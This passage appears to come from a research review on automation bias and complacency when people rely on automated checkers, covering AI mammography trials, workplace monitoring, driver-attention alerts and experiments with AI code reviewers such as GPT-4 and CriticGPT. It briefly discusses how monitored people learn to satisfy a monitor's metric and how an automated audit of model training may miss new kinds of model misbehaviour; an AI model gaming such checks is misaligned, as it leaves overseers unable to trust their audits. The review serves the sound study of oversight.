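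*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

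Cancers discovered between screenings, as many missed cancers are, occurred in 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

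MASAI is compatible with the reader experiments. Suppose an AI finds 68% of cancers, and radiologists act on all of those but find only 39% of the cancers it misses, as Taib's readers did. Together they detect 80%, about what the trial found. If the radiologists still found 71% of the cancers the AI missed, the total would be 91%. These figures are only illustrative, because the cancers in Taib's test were deliberately selected, but they show how a screening programme could improve on its old results even if complacency made its radiologists miss many cancers. Nobody in the trial measured what the same radiologists would have found unaided, so its results can't show whether that happened.

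Automated checkers can also shift attention in a useful way. In an earlier eye-tracking study led by Gommers, radiologists using AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that their detection also improved. This shift puts women at risk if their cancer lies in an area the AI did not flag.

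The trade is worthwhile only if the software is good enough. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that American clinics widely adopted the older detection software before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. Newer systems are better, but MASAI is one trial in one country. In November 2026 England began a three-year trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

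### Rare faults are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described how people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is now called the low-prevalence effect. After hundreds of images without a target, a searcher tends to give up sooner on each one and to need stronger evidence before reporting anything. Airport security staff face the same problem, and their employers insert fake threats into the X-ray images of bags to counter it.

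The effect can occur even when reviewers don't trust a tool too much. A reviewer could know a scanner's exact miss rate, intend to search as hard as ever, and still do worse because the scanner has left so little to find.

A filter can also make faults more common for the next reader, if it removes clean cases instead of faulty ones. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe considers an AI that removes half of all mammograms from the radiologists' workload. If about 0.4% of the women screened have cancer, the share among the remaining cases at most doubles, to 0.8%. Wolfe wonders whether readers would behave as if it had risen much further. Meta's RADAR is a similar filter, since it lets some low-risk changes through without a human reader. A scanner makes faults rarer for reviewers if the author fixes its findings before review. Two tools with the same catch rate could therefore leave reviewers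 with quite different proportions of faulty changes.

The rarity of cancer also makes it harder to apply the laboratory results to clinics. Two thirds of the cases in Taib's test set contained cancer, a far higher proportion than readers see in real screening. Readers in a clinic might catch even fewer of the AI's misses. They would also catch fewer cancers without the AI, so it isn't clear whether the gap between reading with and without it would grow.

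### How large the effect is, and where it fails to appear

The newest attempt to combine the radiology experiments is *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster. It found a pooled odds ratio of 4.89 (confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18), which would lower 80% accuracy to about 45%. But it pools only five studies, and one is the Dratsch experiment, whose figures compare wrong advice with right advice. A 2017 analysis of medical decision aids, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a far smaller effect, with wrong advice making a wrong judgement 26% more likely.

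Other experiments find less harm, or none. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that the feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong. The loss was twice as large among students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Five of the nine that found bias had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend.

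That pattern suggests that some of the published effect is ordinary indifference. Indifference can't explain all of it, since Taib's readers were experts doing something close to their daily work. Experience seems to give partial protection. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, where participants diagnosed ear infections, the fictitious AI misled medical students the most and on balance did not mislead clinicians with eleven or more years of practice. In the Dratsch experiment, very experienced radiologists did better than novices but were still wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

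People can also err by trusting a tool too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. However, the experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It did not test anything like a code review in which the tool misses a fault and reports no problems. Taib's readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer, but not when it raised a false alarm.

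### From cockpits and clinics to code

Several of the conditions that produced complacency are normal in software work. Serious faults are rare once the tools have run, and engineers usually have other tasks to attend to. A scanner that performs the same way every day resembles the constant routine in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. AI code reviewers may be less consistent, strong in one programming language and weak in another, which could keep people alert if they notice the difference. Engineers are also often short of time. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a tool, and the effect may depend on the task.

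None of these experiments followed people for the months or years that an engineer spends with the same tools. The students in Cymek's experiment worked for about 90 minutes. With longer exposure, people might become more complacent, or they might become more careful after a few embarrassing misses.

The biggest difference is that engineers can test their doubts by running the code. A reviewer who suspects a function can try it on an awkward input and get an answer in seconds, while a radiologist has no such way to check whether a shadow on a mammogram is a tumour. Engineers also have more time to catch a mistake. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, and the chance to respond was gone. A reviewer who skims a change on Monday can return to it on Tuesday, and a colleague, another tool or a user may find the fault later. The team can then revert the change.

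These advantages should make a missed fault less harmful in software than in a cockpit, but they give engineers a reason to search less carefully. They also depend on someone becoming suspicious, which a clean report from a tool makes less likely. Even then, reverting a change does not secure a password that has already leaked.

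## Experiments on being monitored and held to account

The automated checkers in those experiments helped their users but did not report on them. An engineer whose scanner findings appear on a manager's dashboard has a reputation to protect and so should have a reason to check more. Research on monitored workers gives that idea only limited support. On average, monitoring changes performance little. People get better at some of the things they have to answer for, but sometimes they find an easier way to satisfy the monitor.

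### Electronic monitoring at work

Employers use software to record how long people talk to customers, what they type and where they are. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 separate samples. Some studies compared monitored and unmonitored people, and others asked employees how closely their employer monitored them.

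The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.03. This held whether researchers measured the quality or the quantity of the work. Monitored people were slightly more stressed, with a correlation of 0.11. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, that would put the monitored group's average stress about a fifth of a standard deviation above the other group's.

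Monitored people also broke workplace rules slightly more often (a correlation of 0.09), although employers often install monitoring to prevent this. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and feel entitled to retaliate. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the others, because it comes from 11 samples, only one of them from a laboratory, and relies on what employees said about themselves or each other. The correlation may also arise because employers monitor more closely where people already break the rules.

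An average near zero can conceal cases in which monitoring helped and cases in which it did harm. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation with performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a workplace where monitoring helps a little would not be unusual. Feedback seems to matter most among the features they examined:

| Correlation of monitoring with | Monitoring with feedback | Monitoring without feedback |
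|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Stress | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.31 | −0.10 |

Both performance figures are compatible with no effect, but the stress figures differ clearly. Scanners and AI code reviewers belong in the column with feedback because their purpose is to give it. Performance targets were associated with lower job satisfaction and no better performance. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) sorted monitoring by its purpose, its invasiveness, its timing and how openly the employer explains it. They found that organizations can expect better attitudes from workers if they monitor more openly and less invasively. A better attitude doesn't necessarily mean closer checking, though a developer who resents a scanner may look for ways around it.

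These averages may be a poor guide to safety tooling. Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues included date from 2009 or earlier, and many of the field studies took place in call centres. The researchers also left out studies of electronic hand-washing monitors in hospitals, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour and a job combines many. A scanner that looks for passwords left in code is more like a hand-washing monitor than like software that rates a whole job.

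Studies of a single measured behaviour tend to find more of an effect. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel consumption, especially when they had a target to meet. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies of monitored employees, found that people whose employer assessed them more often scored better on call quality. Those scores came from the monitoring system's own metrics, so they don't show whether anything outside the metrics improved.

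### What people have to answer for

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested the effect of accountability. The simulated flights were much the same as in Skitka's comparison of students with and without an automated aid, but every student had the aid, and the experimenters varied what students would have to justify. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those who had to answer for their response times or how well they kept the aircraft on target did not show the same improvement.

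That pattern makes sense because keeping the aircraft on target took more constant attention than anything else on the screen. A student who expected questions about it had good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid.

The omission errors were failures to catch events that the aid had not announced, so accountability raised the residual catch rate. This is encouraging for anyone who wants engineers to look beyond a scanner's report, but the students were answering to experimenters who knew about every event, including the ones the aid had missed. A team that tracks only a scanner's findings can't hold anyone to account for what the scanner missed.

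The result did not clearly extend to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. A difference appeared only when the researchers later compared pilots who said they felt accountable with those who did not. Feeling accountable may have made pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more inclined to say they feel accountable. Pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. The same could be true of engineers, whose names are already attached to their changes.

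Two smaller experiments are more favourable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but not when the experimenters held them accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a computer game alongside an automated agent. Wilkins told 20 of them that an interview would follow and the other 20 that nobody was collecting data. No experimenter posed as an authority, but the two groups still differed in how much they shared with the agent and in their scores. Wilkins found differences in only three of the eleven outcomes tested, so the result is only suggestive.

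Wilkins also cites a 1999 review of accountability among people, by Lerner and Tetlock, which found the largest benefits when people knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves and did not know what their audience thought. If they know what the audience wants, they can supply it. Developers can easily learn what a scanner checks for, because its rules are usually written down and they can rerun it until it reports no problems. An AI code reviewer is harder to predict, though a developer who uses the same one for months will learn what it tends to flag. When Wilkins was writing, nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, since most of the experiments were short.

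### Cars that ask for attention

Research on partially automated cars shows how people adapt to a monitor over a longer period. These cars stay in their lane at a set speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. To enforce this, the car checks for signs of attention and reminds the driver when it finds none. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has studied how drivers respond to these reminders.

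In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month and had never used partial automation before. At the time, the car monitored attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it added red icons and increasingly insistent sounds. Finally, it slowed to a stop and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip. The driver could end the sequence by nudging the wheel.

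The volunteers drove about 12,000 miles with the automation on and triggered 3,858 alerts, roughly one every three miles. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of these alerts but were not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Only 72 alerts escalated past the first reminder. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

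Between the first week and the fourth, escalations per thousand miles fell by 64%, while first reminders rose by 26%. Video running from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it showed drivers spending more of that time looking away from the road, doing other things and keeping both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after an alert ended. So the drivers had mostly learned the minimum needed to silence the alarm, though the fall in escalations alone would suggest that they had become more attentive. David Harkey, the institute's president, said people were learning from the cars that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

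The study does not show that the reminders made drivers less attentive than they would have been without them. Every car had reminders, and growing familiarity with the automation could have caused the same change. The researchers also analysed video only from around the alerts, so attention during the rest of each trip is unknown. Mueller and colleagues are fairly hopeful because people learned the rules quickly, so they might also learn to pay real attention if a safeguard required it.

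In a second IIHS study, 29 volunteers borrowed a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with the automation on than when driving unaided. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, whose cars had updated attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had recruited that group differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new reminders helped. In an earlier IIHS study, described in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers' chance of showing signs of disengagement more than doubled over a month with the Volvo system.

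Software teams can do something similar to the nudge. Developers can make many scanners ignore a line by adding a comment to the code, and a reviewer can tick a box saying "I have read this change" without having read it. The parallel isn't exact, because the car's alarm reached only the driver, while a developer who silences a warning usually leaves a trace in the code that a colleague may ask about.

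### Bonus points for secure code

In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a scanner's results affect developers' rewards. Their work grew out of a proposal to pay programmers small sums for making code more secure. The participants were 84 students on a university course in Austria, who spent a semester in 14 teams building multiplayer Android games. The reward was extra marks on the course.

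Every team could earn up to 20 bonus points on top of 200, enough to raise its final mark by a grade. Eight teams earned theirs by reducing the number of issues that three security scanners reported per line of code. The other six earned theirs by improving their results from SonarQube, a tool that checks general code quality. Both groups received both sets of results and knew that someone was scanning their code, so the experiment isolates the effect of attaching a reward to the security scans.

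Teams with the security bonus had a median of about 5 reported issues per 100 lines, compared with 8 for the other teams. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.034), and Rass and colleagues conclude that such incentives measurably improve security.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The difference between the groups was no longer significant once the analysis separated the game servers from the phone apps and accounted for the stage of the project. The first of the three stages carried no bonus, but the regression coefficients imply that by the end of it the security teams' servers already had about 69% fewer reported issues than the other teams' servers. The students knew about the bonus from the start and may have been preparing for it. But the researchers assigned whole course sections to each condition, mostly with different instructors, so differences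 in the teaching or the students could also explain the gap.

There is little sign that the gap grew once points were available, as it should have if the bonus was working. By the end, the security teams' phone apps had about 38% more reported issues than the other teams' apps, but also about 79% more code. For servers, each stage's issue density was on average 4.9 times the previous stage's in the security teams and 2.7 times in the others. By Rass and colleagues' own definition, a ratio above 1 means that the code got worse, yet they read the security teams' higher ratio as a sign of greater effort. The difference between the two ratios was not significant.

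The same scanners determined the bonus and measured the outcome. A team could lower its score by fixing a dangerous flaw, rewriting a harmless line that a scanner had flagged, or adding clean code that diluted the existing issues. Rass and colleagues saw no obvious gaming in the teams' records, but nobody tried to break into the finished games. They also do not compare the groups' SonarQube results, which might have shown whether the security bonus drew effort away from the rest of the code.

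### Faults outside the tool's view

Whether monitoring makes software safer depends partly on what happens to the faults the monitor can't detect. Developers have limited time, and clearing a scanner's list leaves them less of it for other work.

For example, suppose an engineer has four hours to check a change, and divides them between faults that a scanner can detect and hidden faults that it can't. Each kind has a 10% chance of being present, and each hour spent looking for one kind cuts the remaining chance of that kind by about 63%. If both kinds would be equally bad for the engineer, the best plan is to spend two hours on each, which leaves a 1.4% chance of a hidden fault. Suppose instead that the scan results are public, and the embarrassment makes a detectable fault four times as bad for the engineer as a hidden one. The engineer then moves about 40 minutes from hidden faults to detectable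 ones, and the chance of a hidden fault doubles to 2.7%. If the results are private and a detectable fault is only a quarter as bad for the engineer as a hidden one, the engineer moves about 40 minutes to hidden faults instead, and the chance of one falls to 0.7%.

So the same scanner could draw attention towards its blind spots or away from them, depending on who sees its findings. This is the reverse of the usual worry that private tools let people relax. The effect depends on the four hours being fixed, because an engineer who could add time freely would have no reason to neglect the hidden faults. An engineer who rereads a function because of a scanner warning may also notice an unrelated mistake in it.

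The experiments give some evidence that being checked can make people either more or less careful. Tesla drivers got better at the one thing the car measured but watched the road less, at least around the alerts. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's students, by contrast, caught more of what their aid had missed when they had to answer for the accuracy of all their decisions. The effect seems to depend on whether people expect to be judged on the whole result or only on the part that the tool records.

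None of these experiments studied professional engineers whose managers could see what an AI code reviewer or an automated model test had found. Researchers could test this directly by planting some defects that the tool can detect and some that it can't, showing the tool's findings to managers in half the teams, and comparing how many of the defects that the tool can't detect each half caught. The results would also matter for model training, because a team that management judges by an automated audit has most to gain from fixing the behaviours that the audit scores, which may not include a new kind of misbehaviour.

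## Experiments on developers reviewing code

Only a few experiments have given working developers an AI code reviewer and measured what they still found on their own. In the most informative one, GPT-4 had already marked about two fifths of the planted defects, but developers who started from its comments caught no more of the planted defects than developers who started without them.

### Twenty-nine developers and three kinds of review

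For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 people with an average of 11 years' programming experience, 28 of whom were working developers. They planted 48 defects in total across Java and Python versions of six small programs, such as a tic-tac-toe game and a to-do list. Most were faults that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that contradicted the program. The rest made the programs behave incorrectly. For example, one function converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

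Each developer received three programs to review. One came with no comments and another with a review by GPT-4. For the third, the researchers wrote a review that identified every planted defect, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that it was automated. Developers could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each condition.

| | No automated review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
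|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects in the supplied review (average) | none | 42% | 100% |
| Planted defects in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
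| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average, so their final reviews were longer and raised more issues. Many of the extra issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3 and gave the planted defects an average of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other problems GPT-4 had raised.

The line counts show that reviewers tended to comment where GPT-4 had commented. A typical review covered about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it, but unaided developers differed more in where they looked. In three unaided reviews of one program, developers raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had mentioned, compared with three such issues in three reviews that started from GPT-4's comments. When a team assigns two people to a change so that each can catch what the other misses, they are more likely to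 miss the same problems if both read the tool's comments first.

There is no sign that the developers given GPT-4's review put in less effort. They took longer on average, although the differences in time were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Their confidence did not differ significantly either. But reading nine comments and checking each against the code takes time that a developer could have spent searching for other faults, so a supplied review might reduce that search even if the developer works just as hard.

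### One in seven of the tool's misses

The catch rate formula gives an idea of how much the developers added. GPT-4's catch rate was 42%, and unaided developers caught 50%. If developers with GPT-4's review had caught half of what it missed, the combined rate would have been

42% + 58% × 50% = 71%

GPT-4 found 42% of the defects, and developers working with it found 50%. This implies that developers caught about 14% of the defects GPT-4 missed, a residual catch rate of (50 − 42) / 58. The lowest residual catch rate in the cockpit, circuit-board and mammogram experiments was 39%.

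The estimate is rough because it subtracts an average from a median, which can mislead when the results are skewed, and because it assumes that developers kept every correct comment. If they deleted 11% of GPT-4's correct comments, the same share as they deleted overall, they must have found more problems themselves, and the residual rate rises to about 22%.

The sample is also small, with only about 96 chances to catch a planted defect in each condition. Tufano and colleagues also fitted a regression, which avoids mixing averages with medians. For a defect that unaided developers would find half the time, its standard error implies that developers with GPT-4's review would find it between 33% and 66% of the time. That range just excludes the 71% expected if developers and GPT-4 caught defects independently. But the regression treats each defect as separate evidence, although the same developer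 often reviewed several, so the true range is probably wider. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that developers and GPT-4 together fell short of 71%, but poor evidence about whether GPT-4 helped a little or did some harm.

Some of the shortfall may also arise because GPT-4 missed the harder defects and found ones that developers would have found anyway. In the extreme case, unaided developers would find every defect that GPT-4 found, and would need to find only 14% of the defects it missed to reach 50% overall. That is the same rate implied for developers with the review, so the review would not have made them any worse at finding the defects it missed. If unaided developers instead found three quarters of what GPT-4 found, they would find about 32% of the defects it missed, and the fall to 14% with the review would be a serious loss.

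Tufano and colleagues don't report which defects the unaided developers found, so we can't tell from the published averages how much of the shortfall comes from overlap. Complete overlap seems unlikely, since GPT-4 missed the hexadecimal error, which a careful reader could plausibly catch. Anyone could use the researchers' released data to calculate how often unaided developers found the defects that GPT-4 missed.

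### Stronger reviewers

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and AI code reviewers have improved a lot since. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), for example, examines how Claude 5.5 models handle patches that look plausible but are wrong. When a tool catches more faults, fewer escape because people overlook its misses. Suppose that people find 14% of the tool's misses when they could have found 50%. With a tool that catches 42% of faults, about 50 in every hundred escape instead of 29. With a tool that catches 90%, about 9 escape instead of 5. The difference is much smaller with the better tool, but in both cases about 70% more faults escape than if people had found half of the misses.

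The complete-review condition gives a hint about whether people would search less with a stronger tool. It can't be used to calculate a residual catch rate, because the supplied review already included every planted defect. But the programs also had other flaws, and developers still reported them. Their final reviews raised 9.6 issues on average, 4.0 of them from the supplied review, so they added 5.6 of their own. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted defects, leaving 5.7 others. These figures are approximate, but they suggest that developers given an excellent review kept looking for other problems.

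The developers had not used the tool before, though, and developers who had seen it be right for months might behave differently. The issues they added may also have been minor.

OpenAI ran an earlier test with CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that it had trained to criticize code and that was better at finding bugs than the people who used it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed code that ChatGPT had written, typically taking about 50 minutes. Some started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. This group often deleted comments and less often added any.

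Raters judged reviews by people using CriticGPT to be more comprehensive than those by people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. People mainly improved the reviews by removing false alarms. The edited reviews contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though still more than reviews by people working alone. Similarly, people working with GPT-4 judged the list of faults they were given and added few serious ones.

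In both experiments, reviewers started with the tool's comments as a first draft of their own review, which may encourage people to edit those comments instead of looking for problems themselves. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before they see the tool's output.

In OpenAI's study, CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, but some reviewers who had the critique did recognise serious problems that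 an earlier reader had missed.

The critics were less useful on hard problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem was correct, without running the code. An early version of the critic didn't significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions from a similar model to find wrong ones that were hard to tell from right ones. The critic had one attempt at each and couldn't find the bugs in them. It was likely to miss the same bugs that the contractors most needed help with.

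### When an existing comment helps

Seeing existing comments doesn't always narrow a review. Most code review tools let reviewers see what colleagues have already written. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether this distracts reviewers by asking 85 developers to each review one of two code changes. Some saw an existing comment that pointed out a bug, and others saw no comment. Each change also contained a second bug of the same type and a bug of another type.

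The researchers expected the comment to make people better at finding the second bug and worse at finding the unrelated one. For three of the four bugs, they found no evidence of a difference. The exception was a missing check for a null value (an absent input), a kind of bug reviewers don't normally look for. Developers who had seen a comment about one such bug were much more likely to find the other, and no less likely to find the bug of a different type. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments work as reminders. But each group had only about 21 developers for each change, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in people's ability to find the unrelated bug.

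The result is compatible with what happened with GPT-4. A list of nine comments looks more like a finished review than a single comment from a colleague does, and it takes much longer to check. If either difference is the explanation, an AI reviewer that posted one or two examples of an easily forgotten kind of fault might help people more than one that posted everything it found. None of these experiments tested that.

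### Code with an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers read code more or less carefully when it is labelled as AI-written. It tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each segment carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they read it should come from the label.

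Practitioners looked longer at labelled code. They spent almost no extra time on the simplest segments, about 5 seconds more on a denser segment that otherwise took 15, and 15 seconds (60%) more on a complex function of 25 lines. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, but the same code from an AI looked suspicious.

Khojah and colleagues measured how far participants' eyes jumped between fixations, on the assumption that shorter jumps mean closer reading. The average jump was about the same length with and without the label, even though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers conclude that the extra time did not make the reviews more thorough.

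That conclusion depends heavily on one measure. People who look longer at each line may be thinking harder about it, even if their eyes jump the same distance. They may also have spent little of the extra time looking for faults. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it, some to check that the code did what the prompt asked and others to understand what the code was for. The researchers could have settled the matter by scoring who found the faults they had planted in the files, but they did not.

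In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) gave ten students six patches to a large charting program and randomly labelled each as the work of a person or of an automatic repair tool. The label had no significant effect on how long the students took, how accurate they were or how many patches they accepted. But they spent more effort looking at the code when they thought a person had written the patch, and more looking at the tests when they thought a machine had.

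Looking at the tests can be a poor way to check a machine-generated patch, though it is reasonable for a stranger's patch. Bertram and colleagues note that automatically generated patches often fit the available tests too closely and fail to fix the underlying problem. A reviewer who consults those tests would see such a patch pass. The experiment had only ten students, too few to show whether their shift toward the tests made them miss anything. Khojah's participants couldn't have made the same shift because the researchers gave them no tests.

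Labels that have nothing to do with AI can also change how people review code. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students patches labelled with a high or low priority and a senior or junior author. The priority label affected how long the students took and where they looked, but not whether they accepted the patch, and the students didn't report that it had influenced them. All three experiments found that labels changed how people read code, but none showed that a label changed how many faults people caught.

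### Questioning an AI partner

Developers sometimes write code in pairs and check each other's ideas as they go. Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, compared this with using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the developer types. They asked 19 computer science students to add functions to a password manager in 45 minutes. Twelve worked in six pairs, and the other seven worked alone with Copilot while thinking aloud.

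The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge. They then noted how each episode ended, for example with the person understanding the point or accepting it on trust. Students with Copilot ended episodes on trust more than twice as often as the human pairs. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, who led the research group, attributes this to complacency and describes a tendency to assume that the AI's output is "probably good enough".

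There are other ways to read the result. The study compares shares of episodes, and human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session while students with Copilot averaged 18, so the two groups may have accepted similar numbers of suggestions on trust per session. Students also had no practical way to ask this version of Copilot to explain a suggestion. A student working alone has less need than one in a pair to say aloud that a point makes sense. In addition, one person did nearly all the coding of the recordings.

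Welter and colleagues did not count faults in the finished code, but they did see Copilot prevent some. Most of the students who worked with Copilot had never used the database library and forgot the command that saves changes. When Copilot suggested the command in one function, students realised they needed it in the others too. As with the null checks in Spadini's experiment, one reminder made people look for the same omission elsewhere.

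### Authors with an AI assistant

Perry and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on people writing code, reported in *Do users write more insecure code with AI assistants?* They gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security, and gave some of them an assistant built on an early OpenAI model. According to the summary in *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), people with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure.

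Later experiments have had more mixed results. Biolo and colleagues cite one by Sandoval and colleagues, in which 58 people worked on a single task in C and the assistant made only a marginal difference to security. In another, by Asare and colleagues, 25 people worked on two problems involving memory errors, and Copilot improved security on the harder one. The effect seems to depend on the task and presumably on the model, since an assistant that suggests safe code can make even a careless developer's code safer.

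People can also follow an assistant's bad advice even after a warning. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, an obsolete and insecure way to protect passwords. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame people's reliance on the assistant.

All these experiments concern assistants that write or recommend code, so they can't show what happens when a tool checks it. A developer with a bad assistant may submit insecure code because the assistant wrote it, because the developer stopped thinking about security, or both. Perry's participants gave their own work higher ratings, which suggests that some had become less careful, but a developer can examine code closely and still be wrong about it.

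Steenhoek and colleagues watched 17 professional developers use a tool closer to a checker, a plug-in that looks for security holes in their own code and proposes repairs. The developers found only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its repairs useful without significant problems. A developer who learns that most alerts are unhelpful has good reason to stop reading them, and may then miss a useful one. That would be a response to a poor tool rather than complacency. The study was observational and had no comparison group, so it can't show how carefully the same developers would have worked without the plug-in.

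*Helpful or Harmful?* is mainly a plan for an experiment. Biolo and colleagues intend to have 60 freelance developers repair security holes with and without an AI assistant. The developers can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. The researchers will use hidden tests to check whether each repair removed the hole or only satisfied the visible tests. They predict that such "fake fixes" will be more common with the assistant.

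The only reported results come from a pilot with eight doctoral students, who submitted 16 repairs in each condition. With the assistant, eight repairs worked and were secure, compared with seven without it. There were two fake fixes without the assistant and none with it, which is the opposite of the prediction. These differences are far too small to draw any conclusion from. The assistant was GPT-4o mini, a small model even by 2025 standards. The students also said they had trusted its output with little verification because they didn't understand the databases involved.

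### Authors who expect a checker

Developers may take less care because they know that a tool or a colleague will check their work. Almost no experiments have tested this. Tufano and colleagues studied only reviewers and left the effect on people who submit code to future research. The Austrian experiment with bonus marks did study people who write code, but it had no teams without scanners for comparison.

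The pilot by Biolo and colleagues has a similar gap. Some participants noticed that they could make the visible tests pass by changing a single line, the kind of shortcut people might be more likely to take when they know a tool will check their work. But everyone had the visible tests, with or without the AI assistant, so the pilot can't show whether people would have repaired the code more carefully without the tests.

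Researchers could directly test whether AI review changes how carefully developers work by giving them the same programming task and telling some that an AI reviewer would check the result, some that a colleague would, and some that it would go straight into use. They would then count the faults in each submission before any review. The developers would have to believe what they were told, and careless work would need to have consequences for them, as it does in their jobs. To separate the effect of having a safety net from that of being observed, researchers could tell some developers that only they would see the AI reviewer's comments and others that their manager would too.

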